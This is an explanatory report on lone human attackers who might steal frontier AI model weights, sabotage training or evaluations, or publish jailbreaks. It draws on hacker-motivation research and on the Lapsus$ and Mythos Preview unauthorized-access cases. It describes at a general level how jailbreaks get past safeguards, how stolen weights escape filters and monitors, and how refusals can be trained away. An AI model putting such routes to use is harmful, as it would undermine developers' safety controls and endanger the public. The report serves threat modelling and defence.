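# Lone human attackers as a threat to AI model weights and safety controls

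## What is a lone attacker, and what is there to attack?

A lone attacker is a person who decides on and carries out an attack without direction from a state, a company or a criminal group. The targets are frontier models, which are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, and the controls their developers put around them. One person might steal such a model, damage it, or find and share a prompt that gets past its restrictions. These acts require very different skills and access, and they harm different people.

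### The model and its controls

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model without its developer.

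Model weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than making one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that using such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Apart from the weights, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Despite the low cost per token, computing power is an obstacle for one person. RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes in 2024 and expected them to grow, and few hobbyists own machines that can run a model of that size.

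Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A hosting site can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but people who already saved it can keep running it and post it elsewhere. The same is true of a stolen file. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once or close the account of a customer who misuses it, but it can't do either when the copy is on a stranger's computer.

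Safety controls are the measures that limit what a model does or who can use it. Some are built into the weights. Developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, reward the model for refusing harmful requests, and train it to resist tricks that have worked before. Any copy of the weights keeps the resulting refusals, although someone who holds the weights can remove them with further training. Other controls are separate from the weights. Filters check what users type and what the model produces, and monitors check usage for signs of misuse, but someone who steals only the weights can run the model without either.

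Access rules usually let customers send requests to a closed model and sometimes adjust a version of it, but not read its weights. The rules for the company's own staff have to distinguish more levels of access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers count separately the staff who can query an internal model, those who can retrain it and those who can reach its weights. It also recommends counting the people with access to "helpful-only" versions, which companies keep for testing and which lack the usual refusals. To protect against their own staff, developers can monitor internal use, for example by logging what employees do with a model, and require several people to approve a sensitive operation.

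The training process is also a possible target, because it produces the model's refusals. A person who can alter the data, the tests or the code can weaken a model while it is still being built.

### Theft, sabotage and jailbreaks

Weight theft means copying the weights without the developer's permission and taking the copy out of the developer's control. This includes a leak if the person who held the weights had no right to pass them on. Whether a leak counts as theft hardly matters to anyone worried about what happens to the copy afterwards, but it affects how to read the record. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, while Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. They can both be right if "theft" excludes leaks.

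Stealing a developer's know-how is different from stealing its model weights, and easier. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can keep weights together on guarded servers, whereas its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. An engineer can memorise a training method but not terabytes of weights. A conviction for stealing trade secrets is therefore weak evidence that the same person could have stolen the weights.

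Someone stealing a model's weights needs a way to reach the file and move it unnoticed, and machines to run it on. The developer loses an expensive asset, and the public faces a capable model in the hands of someone who can remove its refusals and has no reputation or customers to protect. The added danger to the public depends on what anyone can already download legally. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the thief's advantage shrinks quickly. It is largest for models that the developer has not yet released. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

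Sabotage is deliberate damage to a model, its training or its safeguards. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a general definition that covers acts from wrecking equipment to deleting code. Delaney and colleagues add a slower kind that is specific to AI. Someone corrupts training data, evaluations or code so that later models are worse or less safe, and the damage builds up from one model to the next. Unlike a thief, who only needs to read files, a saboteur must be able to change them. Deleting files takes little expertise, but colleagues notice it quickly. Making a subtle change requires a good understanding of which details other people check. An outsider who hasn't broken in has at best an indirect route, such as planting material online in the hope that a developer collects it for training. Sabotage harms the developer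 first, but if a weakened safeguard reaches a released model, the victims may be people with no connection to the company.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works for most kinds of blocked request. Neither changes the model's weights. Creating a jailbreak takes only an ordinary account, patience and some ingenuity, so far more people can do it than can carry out theft or sabotage. Jailbreaks mainly harm the victims of what users do with the output. They can also harm honest users, since stricter enforcement sometimes gets in the way of legitimate research.

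Finding a jailbreak and spreading it are different acts, often done by different people. A researcher who finds one and reports it privately to the developer has not attacked anyone. Someone who posts it gives it to people who could not have found it themselves. Unlike a stolen copy of the model, a published jailbreak can stop working, because the developer can train the model against it. Somebody then looks for a new one.

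People who retrain a published open-weight model to remove its refusals fit none of these descriptions, since the developer gave them the weights. They still matter, because a person who wants an unrestricted model and can accept one that is some months behind has less reason to attack a closed model.

All of these acts differ depending on whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, intern or contractor, or a former one whose access still works. An outsider starts with no more access than an ordinary customer. CISA defines insiders more broadly, including anyone who ever had access to an organisation or has knowledge of its resources. That is sensible for a security office deciding whom to worry about, but it blurs the distinction that matters here, which is whether a person has to break in. A former engineer with a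 closed account knows where to look but still has to break in. CISA also includes employees who cause harm carelessly or accidentally, who can do great damage but are not attackers.

### Who counts as lone

Most of the argument over the word "lone" comes from research on terrorism. Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn (2015), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, report on a workshop in The Hague where academics and security professionals tried to agree on a definition. Most accepted that a lone actor prepares and carries out the attack without direct support, and that nobody else directs the decision. Some wanted to count only single individuals, arguing that members of even a tiny group radicalise one another. Others wanted to include groups of two or three, arguing that prevention depends on whether the plotters talk to outsiders whom the authorities might notice. The workshop produced a narrow definition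 for a single perpetrator and a broader one, for collecting cases, that includes small cells.

A few years earlier, *A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism* (Borum, Fein and Vossekuil, 2012) had suggested placing each case on scales instead of sorting cases into fixed types. One scale measures how much help the attacker had, with "solo" meaning none and "lone" meaning one or two helpers. Another measures how far somebody else chose the target or the method. An attacker can be alone at the scene and still have had help or direction. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded an airliner bound for Detroit by himself in 2009 and tried to blow it up, but other people had built his bomb, and he reportedly said that al-Qa'ida had directed him. Borum and colleagues see him as arguably no more of a lone offender than a typical suicide bomber.

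For attacks on AI models, the better test of whether an attacker is alone is whether anyone directs them. An organisation behind an attack supplies money, specialists and time, and it can replace a recruit who loses heart or goes to prison. A person whom nobody directs has only what they can gather, and the attempt ends when they give up. The terrorism definitions exclude people who act purely for personal gain, but that exclusion must be dropped here, because a thief who hopes to sell a model is as much a lone attacker as someone with a cause.

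A hobbyist who uses tools that other people wrote is still a lone attacker. Borum and colleagues would class the tools as material support, but a programmer who offers software to anyone who wants it has not picked the target. Advice from an AI model is the same kind of support. If the toolmaker assigns targets and takes a share of the proceeds, the hobbyist is working for a criminal group and is no longer a lone attacker.

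Two brothers who plan an attack together also count as lone attackers, though they are a borderline case. No organisation backs them, and their resources are much closer to one person's than to a state's. But a brother can share the work, talk the other out of the attack or turn him in, so a case involving a pair needs to be labelled as one. Attackers with more than the one or two helpers that Borum and colleagues allow are better described as a group.

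The employee who steals for a foreign start-up is the hardest case to classify, because the answer depends on when the start-up became involved, not on who eventually profits, and outsiders rarely know that date. If the start-up asked for the files or paid for them in advance, it directed the theft, and CISA would call this a collusive threat. An employee who takes the files first and then looks for a buyer or a better job counts as lone, and so does one who plans to found the start-up.

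A person can belong to a chat group and still count as a lone attacker. Borum and colleagues distinguish material support from "expressive" support, such as approval and encouragement. Someone whose online friends offer only encouragement still makes the decision alone. Once the members divide up the work and choose targets together, they are a criminal group, however informal.

A whistleblower who lawfully discloses documents is not an attacker. CISA lists unauthorised disclosure of information among the harms insiders cause, but the law allows this disclosure, even if the employer objects. The documents are also not model weights, and disclosing them does not break a safeguard. An employee who publishes the weights is an attacker, even if they act on principle.

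### What an attack needs

Delaney and colleagues organise the risk from insiders around means, motive and opportunity. A lone attacker needs enough skill, a motive and an opportunity, but it is worth adding a fourth condition, which is that restraint has to fail. Many engineers have a grievance, access to something valuable and the ability to damage it, but are held back by conscience, loyalty to colleagues or fear of prison.

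The evidence for treating restraint as a separate, fourth condition is indirect. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 people from the general population and found thrill-seeking and low self-control significantly more common among the terrorists. Those were violent offenders, and most people with poor self-control never attack anything, so the result is little evidence about people who steal software. The practical reason is stronger, because a locked server removes opportunity without changing a would-be thief's wishes, while the threat of prison works only on people who would otherwise act. Attackers' actual motives and skill have to be established from evidence. RAND sorts attackers by skill into five classes, from amateurs to the best-resourced states.

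An attack is plausible when at least one person meets all four conditions at once, which depends heavily on how many people there are. If each of N people has a small chance p of meeting all four, the expected number of such people is N × p, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, provided that the cases are independent. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. If each user had only a one-in-a-billion chance of having the motive, skill and lack of restraint to make and publish a serious jailbreak, there would be about an even chance that at least one such person exists. At a company where 1,000 employees can reach the weights, the same chance per employee would make the risk of theft negligible. It would have to be a million times higher, or one in a thousand, for the chance of at least one thief to reach even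 63 percent.

These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. Multiplying separate estimates for each condition would also mislead, because the conditions are connected. Vetting should make motives rarer among people with access, but somebody who badly wants the weights may apply for a job to get near them. People who enjoy breaking systems tend to become good at it, and better tools let people attempt what was beyond them a year earlier. Bengio and colleagues make a similar judgement about open-weight models. They expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards, and are concerned about the highly motivated few who don't.

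## Who tampers with computer systems, and why?

Researchers have been sorting hackers into types for about thirty years but have not found a typical hacker. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, hackers are as varied as any other group of offenders. *Hacker types, motivations and strategies* (Chng, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reviews 11 published classifications and merges them into 13 types of hacker and seven motives.

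Hacker types are hard to apply to real people because they mix different kinds of traits. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes an older scheme by the researcher Marcus Rogers, in which "novices" run other people's tools for thrills, "internals" are disgruntled employees and "political activists" attack for a cause. The first type describes skill, the second access and the third motive, so an unskilled employee with a political cause fits all three. Motives are easier to work with, though Chng and colleagues stress that hackers often have several at once.

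Edwards and colleagues also list the studies that support each motive: 17 for revenge, 12 for money, 11 for excitement, nine for status, and seven each for curiosity and ideology. These totals depend on what researchers chose to ask about, so they can't be used to rank the motives.

### What offenders report

Curiosity and the pleasure of a challenge are the motives best supported by offenders' own accounts. Weulen Kranenbarg (2021), in *Cyber-Dependent Crime Versus Traditional Crime*, surveyed 268 Dutch adults who had committed cyber-dependent crimes (offences such as hacking that need a computer) and 270 who had committed ordinary crimes such as selling drugs. The questionnaire covered nine reasons for offending, four of them intrinsic, meaning the act is its own reward: curiosity or boredom, fun, challenge, and seeing how far one could go. The others included revenge, delivering a message,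 impressing people and earning something. Intrinsic reasons were by far the most common for computer crimes and distinguished them from ordinary ones. Hardly anyone had committed a computer crime for money.

Madarie (2017), in *Hackers' Motivations*, found a similar ranking among 65 men, most living in the Netherlands, who were recruited from a university, security conferences, online forums and Madarie's own contacts. Forty-four had bypassed the security of an organisation's servers without permission. On a scale from 1 to 5, curiosity and intellectual challenge averaged 4.44, recognition from peers 1.69, justice 1.56, working in a team 1.51 and money 1.24.

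Yet the men who rated curiosity higher did not break in more often. The correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. Madarie suspects that hackers have learned to name curiosity because it is a respectable motive, and that they may not know their real motives. Another possible explanation is that the ratings varied too little to track behaviour closely, since at least half the men gave curiosity the top mark. Curiosity might also explain why people start hacking but not how often they continue.

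The same survey tested the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's general theory of human values, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change, which includes independence and excitement, lies opposite conservation, which includes conformity, tradition and security. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). The men rated how closely 21 short portraits of a person resembled them. As Madarie had predicted, those who were more open to change rated curiosity higher, with a correlation of 0.30. Actual break-ins, however, correlated negatively with regard for conformity, at −0.29. Madarie concludes that hackers may be driven more by what they dislike than by what they value. This is a hint at most, because among dozens of correlations in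 a sample of 65, a few will look significant by chance.

Few hackers admit to wanting status. Madarie summarises a survey in which the company Thycotic asked 127 hackers at a 2014 security conference for their main motive. Fewer than 5 percent named notoriety, while 51 percent named fun or thrills. Weulen Kranenbarg also found that offenders rarely mentioned impressing others or gaining power, according to *Cyber-offenders versus traditional offenders*, a summary of the wider research for the Confederation of European Probation (CEP).

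Hackers' behaviour suggests that status matters more to them than they say. In Madarie's sample, men who cared more about recognition from peers tried to break in somewhat more often. Woo, Kim and Dominick, whose work Madarie also reviews, analysed 462 web pages that hackers had defaced and classed 71 percent as pranks. Hackers had only left a mark, such as a nickname, on 24 percent of all the pages, and had belittled the site's administrator on 37 percent. Defacement attracts people who want an audience, so status matters less among intruders in general than these pages suggest. Hackers probably understate its importance in surveys, since vanity is embarrassing to admit.

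Some attackers act out of grievance, and a review by Edwards and colleagues describes two surveys in which victims and offenders overlapped. Kerstens and Jansen surveyed 6,299 Dutch people aged 10 to 18 and found that victims of online financial crime were more than six times as likely as the general population to report committing such a crime. Hyslip and Holt surveyed customers of booters, which are cheap illegal services that knock websites or gamers offline, and 76 percent of those who answered had themselves been targets of such a service. Neither result proves that people attacked out of revenge, because anyone who spends a lot of time online has more chances both to suffer an attack and to commit one.

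Revenge may also be more common in simple attacks than in difficult ones. Edwards and colleagues also report a comparison of 240 Dutch cybercrime suspects with 219 suspects of ordinary crimes. It found that offenders who had also been victims more often committed crude offences such as guessing a password, while offenders who had not been victims tended to have better technical skills. CREST adds that a stressful event, which differs from person to person, usually prompts a lone hacker to go from thinking about an attack to carrying it out, but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

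How common the profit motive appears depends heavily on whom researchers ask. Only six of Madarie's 65 men considered money a motive. Among 599 people whom the German federal police had questioned about stolen internet accounts, 51 percent gave economic reasons, but only six admitted to breaking into anyone's computer. The others had used account details that somebody else had posted online. Broadhurst and colleagues, whose work Edwards and colleagues review, compared known cases of cybercrime and found the profit motive more apparent in organisations than in individuals. The individuals seemed to care more about libertarian ideology, technical challenge, obsessions with celebrities or revenge on a former employer. This fits the other surveys but rests on a handful of cases.

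Ideology is common in surveys, at least as a side activity. Nineteen of Madarie's 65 men had taken part in hacktivism, which means hacking for a political or social cause, and 26 percent of the booter customers who explained their motives mentioned it. Men in Madarie's survey who rated justice more highly as a motive took part more often, with a correlation of 0.37. But among the 55 who had ever tried to break in, those who put concern for others above their own power and achievement were less likely to have been hacktivists. Nationalism, religion or ethnicity appeared on 18 percent of the defaced pages, and freedom of information or opposition to pornography on 5 percent. Some political hacking may have more to do with rivalry between groups than with principle.

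### What breach records count

Companies' records of break-ins show a very different pattern. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. Outsiders were behind 88 percent of the breaches and insiders 12 percent, down from 18 percent a year earlier.

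Verizon writes that organised crime dominates among outside attackers and that state-affiliated attackers account for close to 15 percent. It gives the exact share for organised crime only in a chart, but the security company Positive Technologies puts it at 87 percent in its summary *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The summary also attributes 88 percent of breaches to financial motives and 13 percent to espionage. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a breach can fall into more than one category. Verizon's own figures for four world regions support the financial share, averaging about 86 percent when weighted by the number of breaches in each region.

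Verizon's figures can't provide a base rate for lone attacks or show that lone attackers cause only a few percent of breaches. Verizon mentions lone hackers as an example of outsiders but publishes no share for them. It also calls criminals "organised" if they work in a systematic, repeatable way, which one person can do. A man who breaks into a dozen companies by the same method and demands money from each could count as organised crime even if he works alone.

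The insider figure is also easy to misread because it includes honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Mistakes of that kind make up nearly 9 percent of all breaches, and deliberate misuse of access accounts for just under 4 percent. The most common motive for misuse, at 60 percent, was convenience, as when an employee emails company data to a private account to work from home. Financial motives accounted for 33 percent, grudges and espionage for 4 percent each, and fun for 2 percent. Insiders who meant to harm their employer or enrich themselves therefore caused perhaps 1 or 2 percent of breaches. Verizon warns that the number of misuse cases it sees depends partly on which organisations contribute data and how well they detect malicious insiders.

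Ideology is rarely the motive in these records. It accounts for 3 percent of simple attacks on web applications, and for 1 or 2 percent of breaches in the few industries where Verizon lists it.

### Why surveys and breach records disagree

The sources disagree partly because surveys count people, while Verizon counts breaches. As an invented example, suppose that 90 curious hackers cause one breach each and ten criminals cause 80 each. Nine in ten of the hackers are then curious, but the criminals cause 800 of the 890 breaches, or about 90 percent. Both findings could therefore be true of the same population.

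Verizon's definition of a breach also leaves out much of what hobbyists do. Taking a website offline rarely exposes any data, so only three of the 5,514 such incidents in the 2026 report counted as breaches. The breach figures would therefore leave out most of what booter customers do, as well as any intruder who looked around, took nothing and left unnoticed. By contrast, a criminal who demands a ransom has to tell the victim, and ransomware (malicious software used to extort payment) appeared in 48 percent of breaches. Verizon gets its data from police forces, forensic and law firms, insurers and similar bodies, and companies mostly turn to them when an attack has done expensive damage.

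Surveys have the opposite problem. Of the 23 studies whose quality Edwards and colleagues assessed, nine were surveys of students or young people, and some counted logging in to another person's Facebook account as cybercrime. Researchers who approach hackers directly mostly hear from volunteers, and professional criminals have little reason to respond. Hyslip and Holt contacted 59,009 booter account holders and received 821 partial responses (1.4 percent). When asked to rate their own skill from 1 to 10, respondents most often chose 10, followed by 1. In a 2003 survey of 729 self-described hackers, over a quarter claimed to have broken into the website of a secret agency.

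Police files contain less of this boasting, but they cover only people the police caught or suspected. In another study in the review, Liao and colleagues examined 595 people reported for computer-assisted fraud. The chance of arrest varied with the type of fraud, and the police were more lenient with offenders under 20, so the files reflect investigators' choices as well as criminals' behaviour.

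Weulen Kranenbarg's survey is the most informative of these sources because the Dutch Public Prosecutor's Office selected the people she invited. All of them had been suspects, yet money was almost absent from their answers. This counts against the idea that intrinsic motives appear only because researchers talk to students. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Dutch prosecutors can't reach ransomware gangs abroad and the suspects could decline to answer.

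The surveys count people rather than breaches, so they are a better guide to which lone attackers might try to tamper with a system than Verizon's records, which are more useful for identifying who does costly damage to companies. A sensible starting assumption is that a lone outsider who tampers with an AI model is more likely to be motivated by curiosity or recognition than by money, and that the few who want money will each make more attempts.

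### How motives mix and change

Booter customers often have mixed motives. When Hyslip and Holt asked why they used the services, the 230 who answered gave an average of about two and a half reasons each. Sixty percent said they were testing a system, 49 percent that they were doing research and 47 percent that they were testing their own abilities. Forty-one percent wanted to affect an online game or an opponent, 26 percent had a political cause, 19 percent said somebody had hired them and 11 percent wanted to hurt a business competitor. Some of the "testing" is surely an excuse, but the less flattering answers overlap too.

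Fifty-four percent of the booter customers said they also ran a service of their own. Together with the 76 percent who had been targets, this suggests how a career might develop. If a rival knocks a teenager out of a game, the teenager might buy the same attack to get even, enjoy it, learn how it works and start selling it. The motive would shift from grievance to curiosity and then to profit, though the earlier motives might remain. The survey asked people only once, so it can't show that these things happened in this order.

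Xu and colleagues studied the histories of six Chinese hackers. The hackers had been interested in computers from an early age, were not challenged enough at school, and began hacking for innocent reasons. Poorly protected systems gave them opportunities, their schools tolerated the hacking, and their friends encouraged it. These cases illustrate how curious teenagers can become offenders, but six are too few to show how often this happens.

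People also stop hacking, and adult responsibilities may stop more of them than a change of heart does. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) followed everyone in Dutch registers who had been an adult suspect of a crime between 2000 and 2012, including 870 suspected of cybercrime. It compared periods in the same person's life, which rules out many differences between people as explanations. Edwards and colleagues report that people were 46 percent less likely to commit cybercrime when they lived with a partner and child, and 19 percent less likely to commit ordinary crime. People were 14 percent more likely to commit cybercrime when they worked in information technology, presumably because the work brings skills and opportunities, although the CEP article notes that the effects of employment were not statistically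 significant.

### What each motive predicts

Attackers with different motives should differ in what they attack, how much they hide and when they give up. Nobody has tested these predictions on people who attack AI models. Some follow from the studies above, and others from what an attacker with a given motive stands to gain.

| Motive | Likely target | Secrecy | What ends the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
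| Curiosity and challenge | Anything difficult or new that is within reach | Hides from the authorities, may tell friends | Success, boredom or an interesting legal alternative |
| Status | Something an audience will recognise | Hides a legal name but advertises the deed | Loss of the audience |
| Grievance | The person or organisation to blame | Hides beforehand, may want the victim to know afterwards | Revenge, or anger that fades |
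| Profit | Whatever brings the most money for the least effort | Hides from everyone except a buyer or the victim | Costs or risks that outgrow the earnings |
| Ideology | A symbol of what the attacker opposes | Hides beforehand, publicises the result | The end of a campaign or a loss of belief |

People who attack out of curiosity should be the easiest to redirect, because they don't need the attack to hurt anyone. In the CEP article, Weulen Kranenbarg recommends helping offenders satisfy their curiosity legally, for example through a job that uses their skills, with ethical guidance and supervision. She expects this to work but urges authorities to evaluate it, and the finding on technology jobs is a reason for caution. Curious attackers can also cause harm by accident, since someone who copies a file just to see whether it is possible still has a copy that others can steal.

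People who want status gain little from an attack that nobody hears about, so they are easier to identify afterwards and more likely to spread what they find, which matters most for jailbreaks. For the same reason, a developer who publicly calls a safeguard unbreakable may attract them. Stealing a model would also impress people, but boasting about it would be far riskier than posting a jailbreak prompt.

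Grievance narrows the target more than any other motive. An angry former customer of one AI company has no reason to attack a rival, however good or bad the rival's security is. The trigger events that CREST describes may help the company notice the danger early, particularly when the angry person is an employee whose manager knows about the dispute. A reward for good behaviour is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants to harm the company.

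An attacker who only wants money will move to an easier victim when a developer improves its security, so modest defences can work even if they would not stop a determined attacker. To make money, a thief of model weights would also have to find a buyer or demand a ransom, and either step reveals the theft to someone who might report it. But a criminal who has been paid has a good reason to attack again, whereas a curious hacker may stop after solving the puzzle.

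CREST says hacktivists typically choose symbolic targets, and the best-known AI companies would fit that description. Broadhurst and colleagues found that online protest tended to be improvised and short-lived, so an ideological attacker may lose interest when public attention moves on. A convinced opponent of AI could still be harder to deter than a thief, because they may see punishment as a sacrifice for the cause. Ideology can also limit what attackers are willing to do. Someone who fears what AI might do has a reason to sabotage a model but not to publish its weights, while someone who believes in free access to software would rather publish the weights than sabotage the model.

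Willingness to stop depends on self-control as well as motive. Student surveys repeatedly link low self-control to online offending, which would suggest that hackers act on impulse and ignore distant penalties, but Weulen Kranenbarg found higher self-control among people who had committed cybercrimes without having been victims. Their crimes were also more sophisticated. In the Cyber Security Coalition's *Unmasking the offender*, the researcher Bekkers likewise contrasts hackers with traditional offenders, citing the latter's low self-control. If that is right, the people most capable of attacking a well-protected AI company are also the most likely to weigh the risks first, and a credible chance of being caught should influence them more than it influences a teenager with a booter account.

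## Do lone attackers really work alone?

Hackers who take orders from nobody may still learn from others, use other people's tools and have an audience for what they do. Everyone who helps with an attack or knows about it affects how likely it is to succeed and how likely it is to be discovered.

### How young hackers find company

Much of the evidence comes from Britain. The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on police intelligence, academic studies and interviews with offenders, though the agency warned that it had interviewed relatively few people. The agency investigates serious and organised crime. In 2015 the average age of its cybercrime suspects was 17, compared with 37 in drugs cases and 39 in economic crime, according to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* The BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*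 reported that many offenders had started on websites about cheating at computer games or on forums about modifying them.

Its follow-up, the National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), found broadly the same routes and described them in more detail. Many young people first encounter cybercrime as victims or friends of victims. The survey of booter customers only suggested that players knocked out of a game by a booter go on to use booters themselves. The agency describes police cases in which children did this, for revenge or to win, but it doesn't count how many offenders followed this route.

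A beginner needs little personal help. Young offenders often learn to use the tools from online videos before they talk to anyone on a forum, and a booter does the technical work for them. But they probably hear about booters from other players, and friends with similar skills sometimes encourage each other to go further. The agency thinks it "likely" (a probability of 55 to 75 percent) that a sense of belonging and prestige within these circles is a key motive for people who move on to worse offences. It gives only a 40 to 50 percent probability that an interest in technology is the main driver.

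Few low-level offenders go on to more serious cybercrime. Of 67 young people the agency studied in connection with booter-type attacks, eight did. Most low-level offenders stop after the police contact them or after they leave the gaming circles that encouraged them. There is also a limit to how much skill they can gain from other hackers, because the most sophisticated hacking forums are exclusively in Russian, which shuts out most British teenagers.

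The agency lists offline isolation as a likely sign of risk and cites a think tank's finding that people who feel isolated are more open to influence from online groups. A teenager who looks like a loner to a parent or teacher may therefore be in contact with many people online.

Academic evidence that friends influence teenagers to hack is limited. *Primary drivers for teenagers' illegal hacking* (Savka, 2025) reviewed ten quantitative studies published since 2020. Only four treated hacking as something teenagers do partly to be accepted by their peers. None of the ten disproved the idea, but this is weak support because most did not pursue it. Half of the studies also relied on a single survey from 2005 to 2007, before today's chat groups existed. Even a strong correlation between teenagers' hacking and their friends' hacking would not show that friends were the cause, because teenagers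 who already hack may look for friends who do the same.

The men in Madarie's survey rated working in a team near the bottom of their motives. This seems to contradict the police evidence, but both can be true if hackers value other people mainly as teachers and spectators and prefer to hack alone. Neither the agency nor Savka estimates how many hackers commit their offences with someone else.

### Lapsus$

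A loose group of young people can break into major organizations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes a group that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies between late 2021 and late 2022. The board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, found no link to any state. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and several were juveniles. The group stole source code, demanded payments it rarely pursued, and quickly moved on to the next victim.

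Lapsus$ and the similar groups that the board examined mostly used well-known tools that other people had written, so their members did not have to be brilliant programmers. The groups bought stolen logins from criminals who specialise in selling them, and some groups paid employees of the companies they were attacking. Lapsus$ advertised as much as $20,000 a week for access to telephone companies. One person with enough money could buy all of this too, but would find it harder to match the groups' ability to deceive employees in several languages.

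Lapsus$ also failed at times. Organisations with several layers of mature defences resisted it best. When the group tried to use its access to an American telephone company to reach the accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, extra protections on those accounts stopped it.

Lapsus$ announced its attacks to an unusually large audience, tens of thousands of followers on the messaging service Telegram, where it also advertised for insiders and held polls on whom to attack next. The group claimed that it only wanted money, but researchers also suspected a desire for notoriety, amusement and political motives. Because the group seldom followed up its extortion demands, notoriety seems a more convincing explanation than money for many of the attacks. The board could not tell whether these mixed motives came from members with different interests or from individuals who ran their own campaigns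 under the group's name. Some attacks that observers attributed to Lapsus$ may have been largely one person's work.

Lapsus$ as a group was too large to count as a lone attacker, even if nobody outside it gave the orders. Verizon's category of organised crime, which covers most recorded breaches, could include both a group like Lapsus$ and a professional ransomware gang.

Publicity made Lapsus$ easier to study. The board used news reports and industry blogs to trace the group's apparent movements, and a journalist had published material from the members' private chats. In March 2022, police in London arrested seven young people in connection with the group. Five days later, Lapsus$ announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted a sample of stolen data. In September it attacked at least two more companies, and police arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire. The group then went quiet.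 The FBI thought this was probably because of the arrests, while the board considered the timing noteworthy but inconclusive. In August 2023 a court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had been a member and had leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail (Lanterman, 2023).

### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had announced that day but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had given access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

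Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the case public. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisals. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members collected information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

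One member of the group worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so was an insider to that firm's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined this person's access with information from a data breach at the AI training start-up Mercor. None of the reports establishes whether this member started the attempt or was persuaded by the others, or whether any member could have managed it alone. Because the members pooled their access and information, the case is better described as the work of a small informal group than of a lone attacker.

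The members reportedly said they were curious. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites, which fits that account. But SiliconANGLE adds that they reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, so their restraint is poor evidence of good intentions. The account of their motives also comes from people with an interest in looking harmless.

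Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the vendor. It did not publicly confirm the contractor's role or the source's further claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group used the model but did not obtain its weights. The headline of a Fortune article, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), makes this distinction easy to miss. The members sent requests to a model on servers that somebody else controlled, so they could no longer use it if their access were cut off. Unauthorised use can still be dangerous while it lasts, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access.

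The same article quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought such an incident was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His argument about numbers is sound, but the access came through a contractor at a vendor, and Anthropic had only a small number of vendors helping with model development, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026). Publicity may have mattered as well, because Mythos was the most famous unreleased model and so an obvious target for people whose hobby was finding such models. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic had effectively issued a challenge through its marketing.

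The case became known because someone disclosed it. There is no public report that Anthropic or the vendor noticed the group first, even though its members had been using the model regularly for two weeks.

### Who knows beforehand

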